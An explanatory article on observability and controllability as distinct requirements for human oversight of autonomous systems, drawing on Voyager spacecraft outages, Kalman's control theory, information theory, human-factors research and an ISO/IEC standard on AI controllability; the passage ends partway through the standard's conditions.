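# Observability and controllability as separate requirements for human oversight of autonomous systems

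## Supervising a machine that acts on its own

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches it and changes its instructions when that seems necessary. Survey drones operate this way, and driverless cars, ships and software agents (programs that work through a task step by step without a person at each step) can too. The person needs to know what the machine is doing and to be able to change what it does. Either requirement can be met without the other. For example, a person may see exactly what a machine is doing but have no way to stop it. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, has exact definitions of two corresponding properties, called observability and controllability.

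People were supervising machines that act on their own long before current AI. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found this arrangement in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rapid transit and deep-ocean robots. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a strict definition by Sheridan, in which one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from" a computer that runs its own control loop over the task. Because people watch the system continually but steer it only occasionally, a fault in the steering can go unnoticed until someone needs to use it.

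### The supervisory loop

Two loops control a drone that inspects a power line. In the inner loop, the drone's sensors measure its position, its computer compares that with the planned route, and its motors correct the difference, all without human help. In the slower outer loop, the drone reports by radio, and a person looks at the report, judges whether all is well, and sends a command back if it isn't.

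The operator is the person who supervises the system and may intervene, from nearby or from another continent. The operator works through an interface, which consists of the screens, alarms, buttons and menus that present reports and accept commands. The downlink is the direction of the data link that carries reports and video from the system to the operator, and the uplink is the direction that carries commands back. These terms come from aircraft and spacecraft, but they also apply to ships and cars. For a software agent, the activity log travels on the downlink and the order to stop travels on the uplink, even if both pass through the same cable.

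A machine's state is the set of quantities that, together with later inputs, determines what it does next. The drone's state includes its position, speed, battery charge and the rest of the route in its memory. An input is anything applied to the machine to change its state, such as the thrust the autopilot sets or the operator's command to come home. An output is anything the machine reports or that someone can measure from outside. State and output are easy to confuse, but the distinction matters. Battery charge is part of the state, for example, but the drone may report only a voltage, from which someone has to work out the charge.

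Sheridan drew the loop in an early diagram, part of which Wilson, Swana and colleagues reproduce in *Humanwashing* (2026). Information flows from the sensors, and instructions flow back to the actuators (the motors, valves and other parts that act on the world). Wilson and colleagues think the word "loop" fits a robot controlled this way but not most automated decision systems, where information comes from many places and the decision does not routinely return to them.

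An operator can supervise an autonomous machine in two ways. In one, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. In the other, it acts by default, and the operator watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approving operator to a gate and the watching operator to a switch, and they reserve "human in the loop" for the first and "human on the loop" for the second. The two are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux regard this small step as a change in kind, because the computer needs the person's approval to act at level 5 but not at level 6.

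If the uplink breaks, a machine that waits for approval does not act, while a machine that acts by default carries on, because the operator's silence is indistinguishable from consent. Waiting is not always safe, since a drone, for example, cannot hover indefinitely. Approval also depends on the operator having enough information to judge the proposal. An operator who clicks "approve" without it will let bad actions through along with good ones.

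One vehicle can mix these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its route unless the person overrides it, and, in an emergency, brakes too fast for anyone to correct it. How the car is supervised therefore depends on the function.

### Seeing and steering

A system is observable to its operator if the operator can tell from the interface, in time to act, as much about what it is doing as the task requires. It is controllable by the operator if the operator can use the available commands to bring it into an acceptable state before harm occurs. We can call these "seeing" and "steering" for short. Either can be present or absent, so there are four combinations.

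| | Operator can steer | Operator cannot steer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can see | Ordinary supervision: the operator notices a fault and commands a remedy | The operator can follow a fault as it develops but cannot correct it |
| Operator cannot see | The operator can send commands but has to guess what the system needs and whether the commands worked | The system is on its own, with whatever fallback behaviour its designers set in advance |

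Research on AI oversight makes much the same distinction. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring, which concerns knowledge, and intervention, which concerns causal influence. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require overseers to have "epistemic access" and "causal power", along with self-control and fitting intentions. They rule out the "mere observer", who can watch a risk materialise but do nothing about it, and anyone who has only pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work.

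The dead stop button shows why the table shouldn't be read as a description of hardware. A remote operator needs a working data link, but the link is far from sufficient. Gaube and colleagues list the other requirements. The relevant information must be available in time, and the overseer must notice it among everything else on the screen and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority and the skill, and there must be an intervention that would work in the situation.

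Spacecraft are still good illustrations, because their communication link can fail in one direction while still working in the other. NASA's Voyager 1 and Voyager 2, launched in 1977, have each gone through one of the mixed cases.

### Voyager 2: data without commands

In 1989, Voyager 2 flew over Neptune's north pole to pass close to the moon Triton, and the manoeuvre bent its path southward. It has headed south ever since and is out of sight of every antenna in the Northern Hemisphere. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the probe, reports in *NASA Contacts Voyager 2 Using Upgraded Deep Space Network Dish* (2020) that only one dish in the Southern Hemisphere, the 70-metre Deep Space Station 43 in Canberra, Australia, has a transmitter with the power and frequency to command it. One of the dish's transmitters had not been replaced in more than 47 years, and in March 2020 NASA took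 the dish out of service for about eleven months of upgrades.

Receiving a spacecraft's signal is easier than sending it commands. Three 34-metre dishes at the same site could together pick up Voyager 2's signal, but none of them could send it commands. For most of a year, the engineers received science data and reports on the spacecraft's health but could not act on either. Arkansas Online's *After long split, Earth and Voyager 2 talking again* reports that NASA could not have fixed anything that went wrong on board during that time.

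The engineers did what they could before the outage. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Antenna Upgrades to Affect Voyager Communications* describes the plan to put Voyager 2 into a quiescent state, in which it would still return science data, and to rely on its onboard fault protection to handle any problems. The risk was real, because in January 2020, only weeks before the outage, the spacecraft had overdrawn its power supply and automatically shut off its science instruments. The upgrade began only after it was back to normal. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, said that the spacecraft would be fine "assuming that everything goes normally", and that the fault protection could handle the rest.

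The operators broke their silence once, on 29 October 2020, when they used newly installed hardware on the big dish to send Voyager 2 a series of commands, the first since mid-March. The spacecraft returned a signal confirming that it had received and executed them. This test of the antenna also reset Voyager 2's command loss timer, which Arkansas Online likens to a dead man's switch. If too long passes without a command from Earth, the timer puts the spacecraft into a protective dormant state. Universe Today quotes Richard Stephenson, who worked in operations at the Canberra complex, as saying that the engineers went back to structural work on the dish shortly after confirming the link. Regular commanding resumed in February 2021.

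These accounts describe no fault during the outage that a command would have fixed. The episode shows that the ability to send commands was missing, but not what harm its absence can cause.

### Voyager 1: commands without data

On 14 November 2023 the other probe, Voyager 1, stopped sending readable data. Its radio signal continued, but the unit that transmits the data had begun to repeat one pattern of ones and zeros as if stuck. In December, NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* (2023) attributed the fault to the flight data subsystem, the onboard computer that packages science and engineering data before it is sent to Earth. Voyager 1 was still receiving and executing commands.

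So the engineers could send commands to Voyager 1, but they could not check its health. In early December they tried to restart the faulty computer and return it to its condition before the trouble began, but the spacecraft still sent back no usable data. Without health data, each command was slow to prepare, because the team had to work out from decades-old documents how it would affect the spacecraft and whether it might cause unintended damage. A signal took 22.5 hours to reach Voyager 1 and the reply took just as long, so the team waited 45 hours to learn whether a command had worked.

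The team began by regaining some ability to observe the computer. On 1 March 2024 it sent what it called a "poke", a command to make the computer try different sequences in its software, in case one of them avoided a corrupted section. The reply on 3 March differed from the rest of the unreadable stream, though it still wasn't in the usual format. An engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew that it contained a readout of the computer's entire memory (NASA, 2024). The engineers could then compare it with a readout from before the failure.

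About 3% of the memory was corrupt, and the engineers suspected a single chip. They could not repair it, so they planned to move the affected code elsewhere. No free location was large enough for all of the code, so they divided it into sections, stored these in different places, and corrected every reference to the old addresses. They first moved the code that packages engineering data, on 18 April (NASA, 2024). Two days later they could check the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months. Restoring the science data took longer. JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024) describes a further command on 19 May and normal science operations by mid-June.

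"Commands without data" is thus a slight exaggeration, since the signal never vanished and the poke returned one very informative output. But the December restart, sent before anyone knew what had gone wrong inside the computer, failed, and the April repair, which came after a diagnosis, worked. The uplink stayed intact for all five months, which kept a repair possible but was not enough to achieve one.

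Voyager 2 later became an example of the bottom right-hand cell too. In July 2023 the laboratory mistakenly pointed the probe's antenna two degrees away from Earth and lost contact. Michigan Public (2023) reports that ground antennas later detected a faint carrier signal (the bare radio wave, too weak here to be of use), and that a station in Australia then sent a very strong transmission telling the probe to turn its antenna back towards Earth. A response came after 37 hours, and full communications resumed. When they sent the command, nobody on Earth could have known that it would get through. An operator who cannot observe a system usually cannot tell whether they can still steer it, so "steer only" and "neither" may look the same to them.

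### What "human on the loop" leaves out

Writers often describe the supervision of autonomous systems with a single label, such as "human on the loop". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes this human as someone who monitors AI systems and intervenes as needed, which assumes that the person can do both. Wilson and colleagues object that the label usually means only that a person can intervene but does not have to, and that it conveys little about actual control or oversight. They think this happens because writers have confused two senses of "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what happens.

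Baum and Laux's definition is more exact, but on its own it covers only controllability. They define a person as on the loop if the process produces its output by default and that person could intervene to prevent, modify or override the result. The Voyager 1 team of December 2023 meets this definition because the spacecraft was executing the team's commands. The Voyager 2 team in the summer of 2020 does not, because it could not intervene, although it was much better informed. Baum and Laux recognize that being able to change the result is not enough, and they add a stricter category, the human overseer, who must be prepared and in a position both to monitor consciously and to intervene.

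Neither Voyager team would have met that standard during its outage, but knowing only that would have been of little use to the people fixing the problems. The Voyager 2 team needed a transmitter, and better displays would not have helped. The Voyager 1 team had transmitters throughout but lacked a readable copy of one computer's memory.

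## Observability and controllability in control theory

Each Voyager team learned what it could and could not do from the condition of its equipment. With a mathematical model of a machine, engineers can work this out on paper, before anyone builds a transmitter or a sensor. The standard model is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the state, a column of n numbers, and dx/dt is the rate at which those numbers change. The columns u and y hold the inputs and outputs. A, B and C are matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A determines how the state changes without any input, B determines how the inputs change the state, and C determines which quantities, or mixtures of quantities, the machine reports. The model is linear, so doubling the starting state and the inputs doubles every later state and output. Few real machines are exactly linear, but many come close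 while they stay near one operating condition.

A simple example is a drone that flies back and forth along a straight line, with no wind and no air resistance. Its state has two entries, its position in metres and its speed in metres per second (negative when it flies backwards). The operator's command sets its acceleration. Position changes at a rate equal to the speed, and speed changes at a rate equal to the commanded acceleration, so the matrices are

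A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [0; 1],

where a semicolon starts a new row. If the drone reports its position, C = [1 0]. If it reports only its speed, C = [0 1].

### Kalman's definitions

The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined observability and controllability in 1960. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, he called a state controllable if some input can bring the system from that state to zero in a finite time. The system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. For the drone, "zero" means at rest at a marked point. Gilbert (1963) quotes another of Kalman's definitions, in which some input can take the system from any state to any desired state in a finite time. The two definitions are equivalent for linear systems in continuous time. A drone that can return to the mark from 100 m away can also fly 100 m out, using the same accelerations with their signs reversed.

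Kalman traces the idea of controllability to a discussion in 1954. Engineers had noticed that, in the usual cases, a controller sending one command per time step could bring the error to exactly zero in a finite number of steps, but nobody could prove this rigorously. The condition that makes this possible became the definition of controllability.

Observability, in Kalman's sense, applies to weighted sums of the state's entries, such as the position, the speed, or the position plus twice the speed. A weighted sum is observable if a finite record of the outputs determines its exact initial value. If every weighted sum is observable, the system is completely observable, and the record determines the whole initial state.

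Kalman assumed that nobody applies an input during the recording. Known inputs do no harm, because one can calculate their effect and subtract it, but an unknown input can make the estimate of the starting state wrong. Suppose the drone reports a position of 40 m and, two seconds later, 52 m. Someone who doesn't know of any acceleration would calculate a starting speed of 6 m/s. If the drone was accelerating at 1 m/s², the acceleration accounts for 2 of the 12 metres, and the starting speed was only 5 m/s.

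These two properties are formal controllability and formal observability. They belong to the equations, and a person appears in neither definition.

### The rank tests

Nobody can try every state and input one at a time, so Kalman reduced each definition to a calculation. The test for controllability places the blocks B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The system is completely controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that it has n columns of which none is a linear combination of the others.

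The columns of B are the directions in which an input immediately moves the state. The columns of AB are the directions in which those changes then move it. For the drone, B = [0; 1], because acceleration changes the speed, and AB = [1; 0], because the speed then changes the position. These two directions are independent, so the rank is 2. This equals the number of state variables, so the drone is completely controllable. Blocks after the first n add no new directions because, as Kalman showed for a single input, once a block is a linear combination of the earlier ones, every later block is too.

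For a system to be observable, the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ must also have rank n. C relates the state to the output, and CA relates it to the output's rate of change. When the drone reports its position, C = [1 0] and CA = [0 1], so the rank is 2. The operator can read the position directly and get the speed from how fast the position changes.

When the drone reports only its speed, C = [0 1] and CA = [0 0], so the rank is 1. Two drones flying at 6 m/s, one 10 m from the mark and the other 500 m from it, will send identical reports forever if they receive the same commands. The operator can calculate from these reports how far each drone has flown, but no analysis of them can determine where it started.

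A command can affect every part of a system without controlling the parts independently. Kalman's example is a pair of identical subsystems that share one input. An operator who sends the same acceleration command to two identical drones can fly either of them anywhere, but the gap between them changes exactly as it would with no operator. The combined state has four variables, a position and a velocity for each drone, but the controllability rank is 2. Similarly, a display that showed only the average of the two positions would make the gap unobservable.

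### Duality

The two tests correspond exactly. Transposing A (swapping its rows and columns) and replacing B with the transpose of C turns the observability test for the original system into the controllability test for a new system, called its dual. Kalman's principle of duality states that a system is completely controllable if and only if its dual is completely observable, and completely observable if and only if its dual is completely controllable. Every theorem about controllability therefore yields a theorem about observability.

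The dual of the position-reporting drone is the acceleration-commanded drone, with position and speed listed in the opposite order. The dual of the speed-reporting drone is a machine whose input shifts its position directly but cannot change its speed. That machine is uncontrollable for the same reason that the speed-reporting drone is unobservable.

Duality relates a system's controllability to the observability of its dual, not to its own observability. We therefore can't infer that a drone is observable from the fact that it is controllable.

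Duality also applies to timing. Kalman worked out when a system that is controllable under continuous command stays controllable if the commands change only at fixed intervals. The system can lose controllability when the interval matches the period of an oscillation. For example, a drone might carry a load that swings on its cable once every four seconds. Holding the drone's acceleration constant for exactly four seconds leaves the swing unchanged, so commands that change every four seconds cannot damp it. Likewise, position reports sent every four seconds show an undisturbed load in the same place each time, so they don't show how fast it is moving there.

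### How either property can fail without the other

The controllability test uses only A and B, and the observability test uses only A and C. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) states the general fact that controllability does not depend on how the outputs are formed and observability does not depend on the inputs.

If the operator's commands stop arriving, B becomes 0. If the reports stop arriving, C becomes 0. The drone then has these ranks:

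| | Commands arrive, B = [0; 1] | Commands do not arrive, B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone reports position, C = [1 0] | Controllability 2, observability 2 | Controllability 0, observability 2 |
| Drone reports speed, C = [0 1] | Controllability 2, observability 1 | Controllability 0, observability 1 |
| Drone reports nothing, C = 0 | Controllability 2, observability 0 | Controllability 0, observability 0 |

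The controllability rank changes only between columns, and the observability rank only between rows. Voyager 2 in 2020 was roughly in the top right cell, and Voyager 1 in late 2023 was near the bottom left one.

Since A appears in both tests, a change in the machine can alter both ranks. The autopilot's actions also belong in A, because they happen without the operator. The autopilot may therefore still be flying the drone competently when B = 0 and the operator has no control.

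### The four parts of a state

Calling the speed-reporting drone "not completely observable" leaves out that the operator can see one of the two quantities. Kalman proved in 1963 that, in suitable coordinates, the state of any linear system splits into four parts. One part is both controllable and observable, one is controllable but unobservable, one is observable but uncontrollable, and one is neither. Any of them may be empty.

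While a drone that reports only its speed can receive commands, its speed and position are both controllable, but only its speed is observable. If the uplink fails, both become uncontrollable, though the speed remains observable.

The parts need not correspond to quantities anyone would think to measure. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit containing an inductor and a capacitor matched in a particular way, with the applied voltage as the input and the current as the output. The average of the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor responds to the voltage but never affects the current. Half the difference between them affects the current but does not respond to the voltage. If that difference is zero, the current follows the voltage and the circuit looks from outside like a plain resistor, whatever is stored inside it.

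Kalman proved that when a system starts at rest, the way its outputs respond to inputs depends only on the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Someone who tests a machine by sending commands and recording the responses therefore learns only about that part. The speed-reporting drone would pass such a test, since its reported speed would follow every command. The simplest model that fits the results would have speed as its only state and omit position.

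### Parts that settle by themselves

Tasks often do not need complete controllability or complete observability. A system is stabilizable if every uncontrollable part of its state settles to zero by itself, and detectable if every unobservable part does. An estimate of an unobservable quantity may start out wrong, but if the quantity is known to settle, the error also shrinks to zero.

The plain drone is not stabilizable without its uplink (B = 0), because it coasts forever at whatever speed it had. Adding air resistance would eventually stop it, but it could stop anywhere, so it still wouldn't be stabilizable. If the drone reports only its speed, it is not detectable either, because an operator who is wrong by 30 m about where it started will stay wrong by 30 m.

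An autopilot can hold the drone at the marked point by accelerating it towards the mark in proportion to its distance and damping its speed. The matrix then becomes A = [0 1; −k −c], where the positive numbers k and c set the strength of the pull and the damping. Position and speed now both settle to zero from any start, so the drone is stabilizable even with B = 0 and detectable even with C = 0. It therefore has both of the weaker properties without a data link, and an operator who knows how the autopilot works knows where the drone will end up.

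That knowledge depends on the model being accurate. If the autopilot fails, A changes, and without reports the operator will not find out. The drone also settles at the point its designers chose, which may be a bad place to be that day. Settling may take a long time, since neither definition limits how long it can take.

The autopilot makes position observable on a drone that reports only its speed, even though the sensor is unchanged. The autopilot pulls harder the farther the drone is from the mark, so the operator can work out the position from how quickly the speed is changing. In the observability test, the second row, CA, changes from [0 0] to [−k −c], which raises the rank from 1 to 2.

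### Time and effort

A rank test for controllability does not show how large an input a manoeuvre needs, or whether that input is physically possible. In 1960 Kalman drew the extreme conclusion that one can bring a completely controllable continuous-time system to zero from any state in as short a time as one likes, by dividing the time into n equal steps and holding the input constant during each.

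The drone needs two steps, one to accelerate and one to brake. To fly 100 m from rest to rest in 10 s, it accelerates at 4 m/s² for 5 s and then brakes at the same rate for 5 s. To make the same trip in 1 s, it would have to accelerate and brake at 400 m/s², about forty times the acceleration of gravity. The controllability rank is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show how much acceleration a trip requires.

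To measure the effort, engineers often use the control energy, which is the square of the input added up over the whole manoeuvre. (Despite the name, it is not the energy drawn from the battery.) The least control energy that will do the job comes from a matrix called the controllability Gramian. *From Controllability to Information* (2025) defines it, for a manoeuvre lasting a time T, as

W(T) = ∫ exp(At) B Bᵀ exp(Aᵀt) dt, taken from 0 to T.

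The superscript T marks a transpose, and exp(At) is the matrix that carries a state forward by a time t when there is no input. Starting from zero, the least energy needed to reach a target state x* is x*ᵀ W(T)⁻¹ x*. For the drone,

W(T) = [T³/3 T²/2; T²/2 T],

and the least energy for a flight of d metres from rest to rest works out at 12d²/T³. As *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) notes, only one input achieves the minimum. The drone starts with an acceleration of 6d/T², reduces it steadily so that it passes through zero at the halfway point, and ends by braking as hard as it first accelerated.

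| Time allowed for 100 m | Control energy of the least-energy flight | Its peak acceleration | Lowest peak acceleration possible on any flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 15 m²/s³ | 1.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 10 s | 120 m²/s³ | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 5 s | 960 m²/s³ | 24 m/s² | 16 m/s² |

Halving the time multiplies the peak acceleration by four and the energy by eight. A drone whose motors can accelerate it at up to 10 m/s² in either direction can make the trip in 10 s but not in 5 s, whatever commands it receives. Its shortest possible time is about 6.3 s.

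Weak motors only make this drone fly more slowly, but for a machine whose state grows when left alone, a limit on the input can make some states impossible to reach. Kalman cites the general result that, when the input is limited, the parts of the state that do not grow by themselves remain controllable from anywhere, while the parts that do grow are controllable only from within a limited region. For example, in the single-state system dx/dt = x + u, where u must lie between −1 and 1, the right input brings x back to zero if x is below 1 in size. If x reaches 1 in size before the correction begins, even the largest input cannot bring it back to zero, however long it is applied. The system still passes the rank test because the test assumes inputs of any size.

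### Measuring the degree of each property

The Gramian measures how controllable a system is, not only whether it is controllable. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) draws this contrast between the Gramian and measures based on rank. Moving the state takes more energy in some directions than in others. In the direction that takes the most, moving it by one unit requires an energy of one divided by the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue (the least amount by which the matrix stretches any direction). If that eigenvalue is zero, no input can move the state in that direction.

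Researchers have also tried averages. The trace of the inverse Gramian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is proportional to the average energy needed to move the system over all directions. According to *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014), this average is infinite if movement in even one direction is impossible. The trace of the Gramian is easier to work with, but according to *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013), maximizing it does not ensure controllability and often leads to a poor choice of where to apply the inputs. If an operator has one responsive drone and one with a dead receiver, the trace for the pair equals the trace for the responsive drone alone, while the smallest eigenvalue for the pair is zero.

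All these measures also depend on the units. Position and speed are different kinds of quantity, and the eigenvalues of the drone's Gramian change if someone records its position in kilometres. A Gramian is therefore most useful for comparing designs in the same units, or for assessing a specific manoeuvre like the 100 m flight.

The observability Gramian has the same form, with A and C in place of A and B:

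M(T) = ∫ exp(Aᵀt) Cᵀ C exp(At) dt, again from 0 to T.

The observability Gramian M(T) measures how strongly the starting state shows up in the outputs over a time T. This matters because real reports contain errors. If the drone reports its position continuously, with random errors that are independent from moment to moment, the variance (the average squared error) of the best estimate of its starting speed is proportional to 12/T³. The energy of the 100 m flight depended on the same expression, as duality suggests. Watching for 5 s instead of 10 s multiplies the variance by eight and the typical error by about 2.8. If the drone reports only its speed, M(T) = [0 0; 0 T], and the entry for position stays zero however long the operator watches.

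### Estimating and steering together

If a system is controllable, then for every starting state there is an input that takes the system to the desired state, but the right input depends on the starting state. Someone who doesn't know that state can choose the right input only by luck. The usual remedy is to estimate the state from the system's outputs and choose the input as if the estimate were correct.

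This policy isn't obviously the best one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that estimation and control are different problems, so the estimate with the smallest possible error isn't necessarily the best basis for control. The separation principle gives conditions under which the policy is still optimal. In the best-known case, the system is linear, the random disturbances and measurement errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the cost to be minimised is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the deviations and inputs. Engineers can then design the estimator from the model of the sensors and disturbances, design the controller as if it could measure the state directly, and combine the two.

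The reason lies in a cancellation. The estimator runs its own copy of the model and corrects it whenever the reports disagree with its predictions. If z is the estimate, then

dz/dt = Az + Bu + L(y − Cz),

where the matrix L sets the strength of the correction. Subtract this from the equation for the true state, and the term Bu, which appears in both, disappears. Apart from random noise, the error e = x − z obeys de/dt = (A − LC)e. The commands do not appear in this equation, so the estimate is equally accurate whether the operator flies the drone gently or violently.

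The controller applies the input u = −Kz, where the matrix K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the estimate z. A K that makes the state settle exists exactly when the system is stabilizable, and an L that makes the error settle exists exactly when the system is detectable. The controller and the estimator work together in flight, but their conditions are separate, and meeting one easily does not make up for failing the other.

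The Bu terms cancel only if they are the same in both equations. *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory* (2018) lists the estimator's having an accurate copy of the outgoing commands as an assumption of the separation principle. An unreliable uplink can violate this assumption. The mathematics needs care even when the copy is accurate. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) describes a circular dependence, in which the control depends on observations that depend on earlier control, and finds that some early treatments used inadmissible shortcuts to avoid it.

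Separation also fails when a command changes what the sensors can measure. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, a term paper written in 2002, compares this to a physician's choice between treating a patient now and ordering a test first. Similarly, a drone operator might command the drone to fly lower for a better camera view. The command moves the drone and improves later estimates, so its value cannot be judged from the movement alone. The "poke" that engineers sent to Voyager 1 in March 2024 was useful mainly because of what the spacecraft sent back.

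### How much one bit of information is worth

Kalman opened his 1960 paper by asking what kind of information a given type of control needs, and how much. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, answer part of the second question with a limit. They measure uncertainty about the state by its entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss that always lands heads has an entropy of zero (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022, *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*). If a drone is equally likely to be in any of eight places, its position has an entropy of three bits.

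To steer a system to a known state from an unknown one is to reduce its entropy. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + information gathered.

Each bit of information the controller gathers about the state lets it reduce the state's entropy by at most one bit more than the most it could achieve without observing the state.

Their simplest example has two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. The system is perfectly controllable, since the controller can produce either result from either known state. But if the two states are equally likely and the controller cannot measure the state, it cannot reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown state leaves it just as unknown. An accurate measurement supplies one bit of information, which lets the controller flip the state only if it is 1, so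 the result is always 0. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the measurement supplies only about 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

A sensor with limited resolution works in much the same way. Suppose the drone is hovering somewhere on a 64 m stretch, with every position equally likely, and the operator can command it to move by any distance. A command chosen without information about the drone's position shifts the 64 m range of possible positions but does not narrow it. If the drone reports which of eight 8 m sections it is in, the operator gains three bits of information. The operator can then move the drone by the distance from the middle of that section to the target, which leaves it within 4 m of the target. Sections half as long would provide one more bit and halve the remaining uncertainty.

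Controllers can also waste information. Touchette and Lloyd consider a position and a measurement error that are both normally distributed with the same spread, so the measurement provides half a bit of information about the position. A controller that corrects by the full measured distance does not reduce the uncertainty, because it replaces the original uncertainty with an equally large measurement error. Correcting by half the distance reduces the uncertainty by the full half bit.

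Some commands reduce uncertainty without any observation. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a hand brake, which acts the same way whatever the vehicle's state. A brake that stops the drone from any speed removes all doubt about its speed, even if the operator has received no report. An operator without a downlink can therefore still have some control, if such a command exists and stopping is safe wherever the drone is.

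In the opposite case, where B = 0, the inequality still allows one bit of reduction for every bit gathered, but no command affects the state, so the controller cannot use the information to change it.

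## How human-factors research, standards and laws state the two requirements

Human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines), standards bodies and lawmakers have written definitions that, unlike Kalman's, include people. They often use the same words with different meanings, so a drone can be controllable under one definition but not another.

### Observability, directability and predictability

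Human-factors research usually pairs observability with directability. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must build both into automated agents from the start. Observability means that users can see what the agents are doing, what they will do next, and how this relates to the process under way. Directability means that users can redirect the agents fluently when they see a need to intervene. They object to blaming "human error" when people and machines fail at a joint task. In their view, many such systems work only because people adapt to machines that neither communicate nor cooperate.

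The word "fluently" makes directability more demanding than formal controllability. A system meets Kalman's definition if a suitable input exists, however hard it is for a person to find. A drone whose operator has to go through six menus to change its route is as controllable in Kalman's sense as one that needs a single button press, but it is less directable.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) makes predictability a separate requirement from observability and directability. Its definitions apply to both the people and the robots that share a task. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others. Predictability means acting predictably enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. Directability is the ability to direct others and take direction from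 them, through advice and warnings as well as commands.

An operator can therefore direct a robot by supplying a judgement it lacks. Johnson and colleagues take an example from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis, in which a robot sends its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decides for itself if no answer comes in time. They also find all three properties missing in an earlier field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch it carry out their commands, did not understand some of its decisions, and had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform.

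Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should provide enough of each of the three properties for the people and machines to do their shared work, rather than as much as possible. Too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

### Why a status report is not a prediction

Suppose the display shows a delivery drone hovering 40 m above a street. The drone may be waiting for another aircraft to pass, preparing to lower a parcel, or about to abandon the delivery and fly home. Its position and speed are the same in each case, but the plan in its memory, which is also part of its state, differs. An operator who can read the plan still needs to know the rules by which the drone changes it to predict what the drone will do. Even then, a gust of wind or a child running into the delivery area could change what happens, and no report of the present state can include these later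 inputs.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why pilots need to know the rules an automatic system follows. In both, a system called MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS could stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, for as long as the reading stayed within its trigger range. During the pause, even an accurate display of its current activity would have shown MCAS as inactive. Boeing had not described MCAS by name in the manuals or the training, so the crew of the first flight did not know the rule that would have let them predict the next push.

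Johnson and colleagues write that predictability comes from agreements made in advance and from models of how the other party behaves. An agreement might be that the hovering drone always flashes a light for ten seconds before it descends. A model can be as simple as a symbol on the screen whose meaning the operator learned in training. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a summary of a 2004 paper by Klein and colleagues, quotes their view that people can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what others will do.

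Christoffersen and Woods include the machine's next action in observability, so the two accounts largely overlap. Treating prediction separately is still useful for designers, because a display can show the current state perfectly without showing the operator what the machine will do next.

### The same terms applied to organisations

*Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) stays closer to Kalman's definitions but applies them to whole organisations. It defines observability as the ability to monitor a system's states, and controllability as the ability to influence the system or move it from one state to another.

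One of their examples is floor cleaning in fast-food restaurants, where slips are a common cause of injury. Many chains require an enzymatic cleaner that must be mixed with cold water, because hot water deactivates the enzymes. In the studies they cite, 62% of employees who used such a cleaner reported mixing it with warm or hot water. Managers are responsible for training the staff, so they have some control over how the staff clean the floors. But they have little opportunity to observe the cleaning, because much of it happens on the night shift, when they are usually away. One proposed remedy is a dispensing station that supplies only cold water, so that staff would use the right temperature even when unobserved.

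Flach and colleagues add that almost any action in an organisation is also a message. When managers at the Millstone nuclear power station disciplined the head of the oversight department over long-standing problems, many employees took it as an attack on independent oversight. This attempt to control the organisation changed what its members thought they could safely report.

### A standard that puts observation inside controllability

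In April 2024 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published a technical specification on AI, TS 8200. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller can be a person or another external agent. Under clause 5.1, a system can achieve controllability if it meets two conditions:

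- It can represent its states to the controller in such a way that the controller can control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which cause its state to change.

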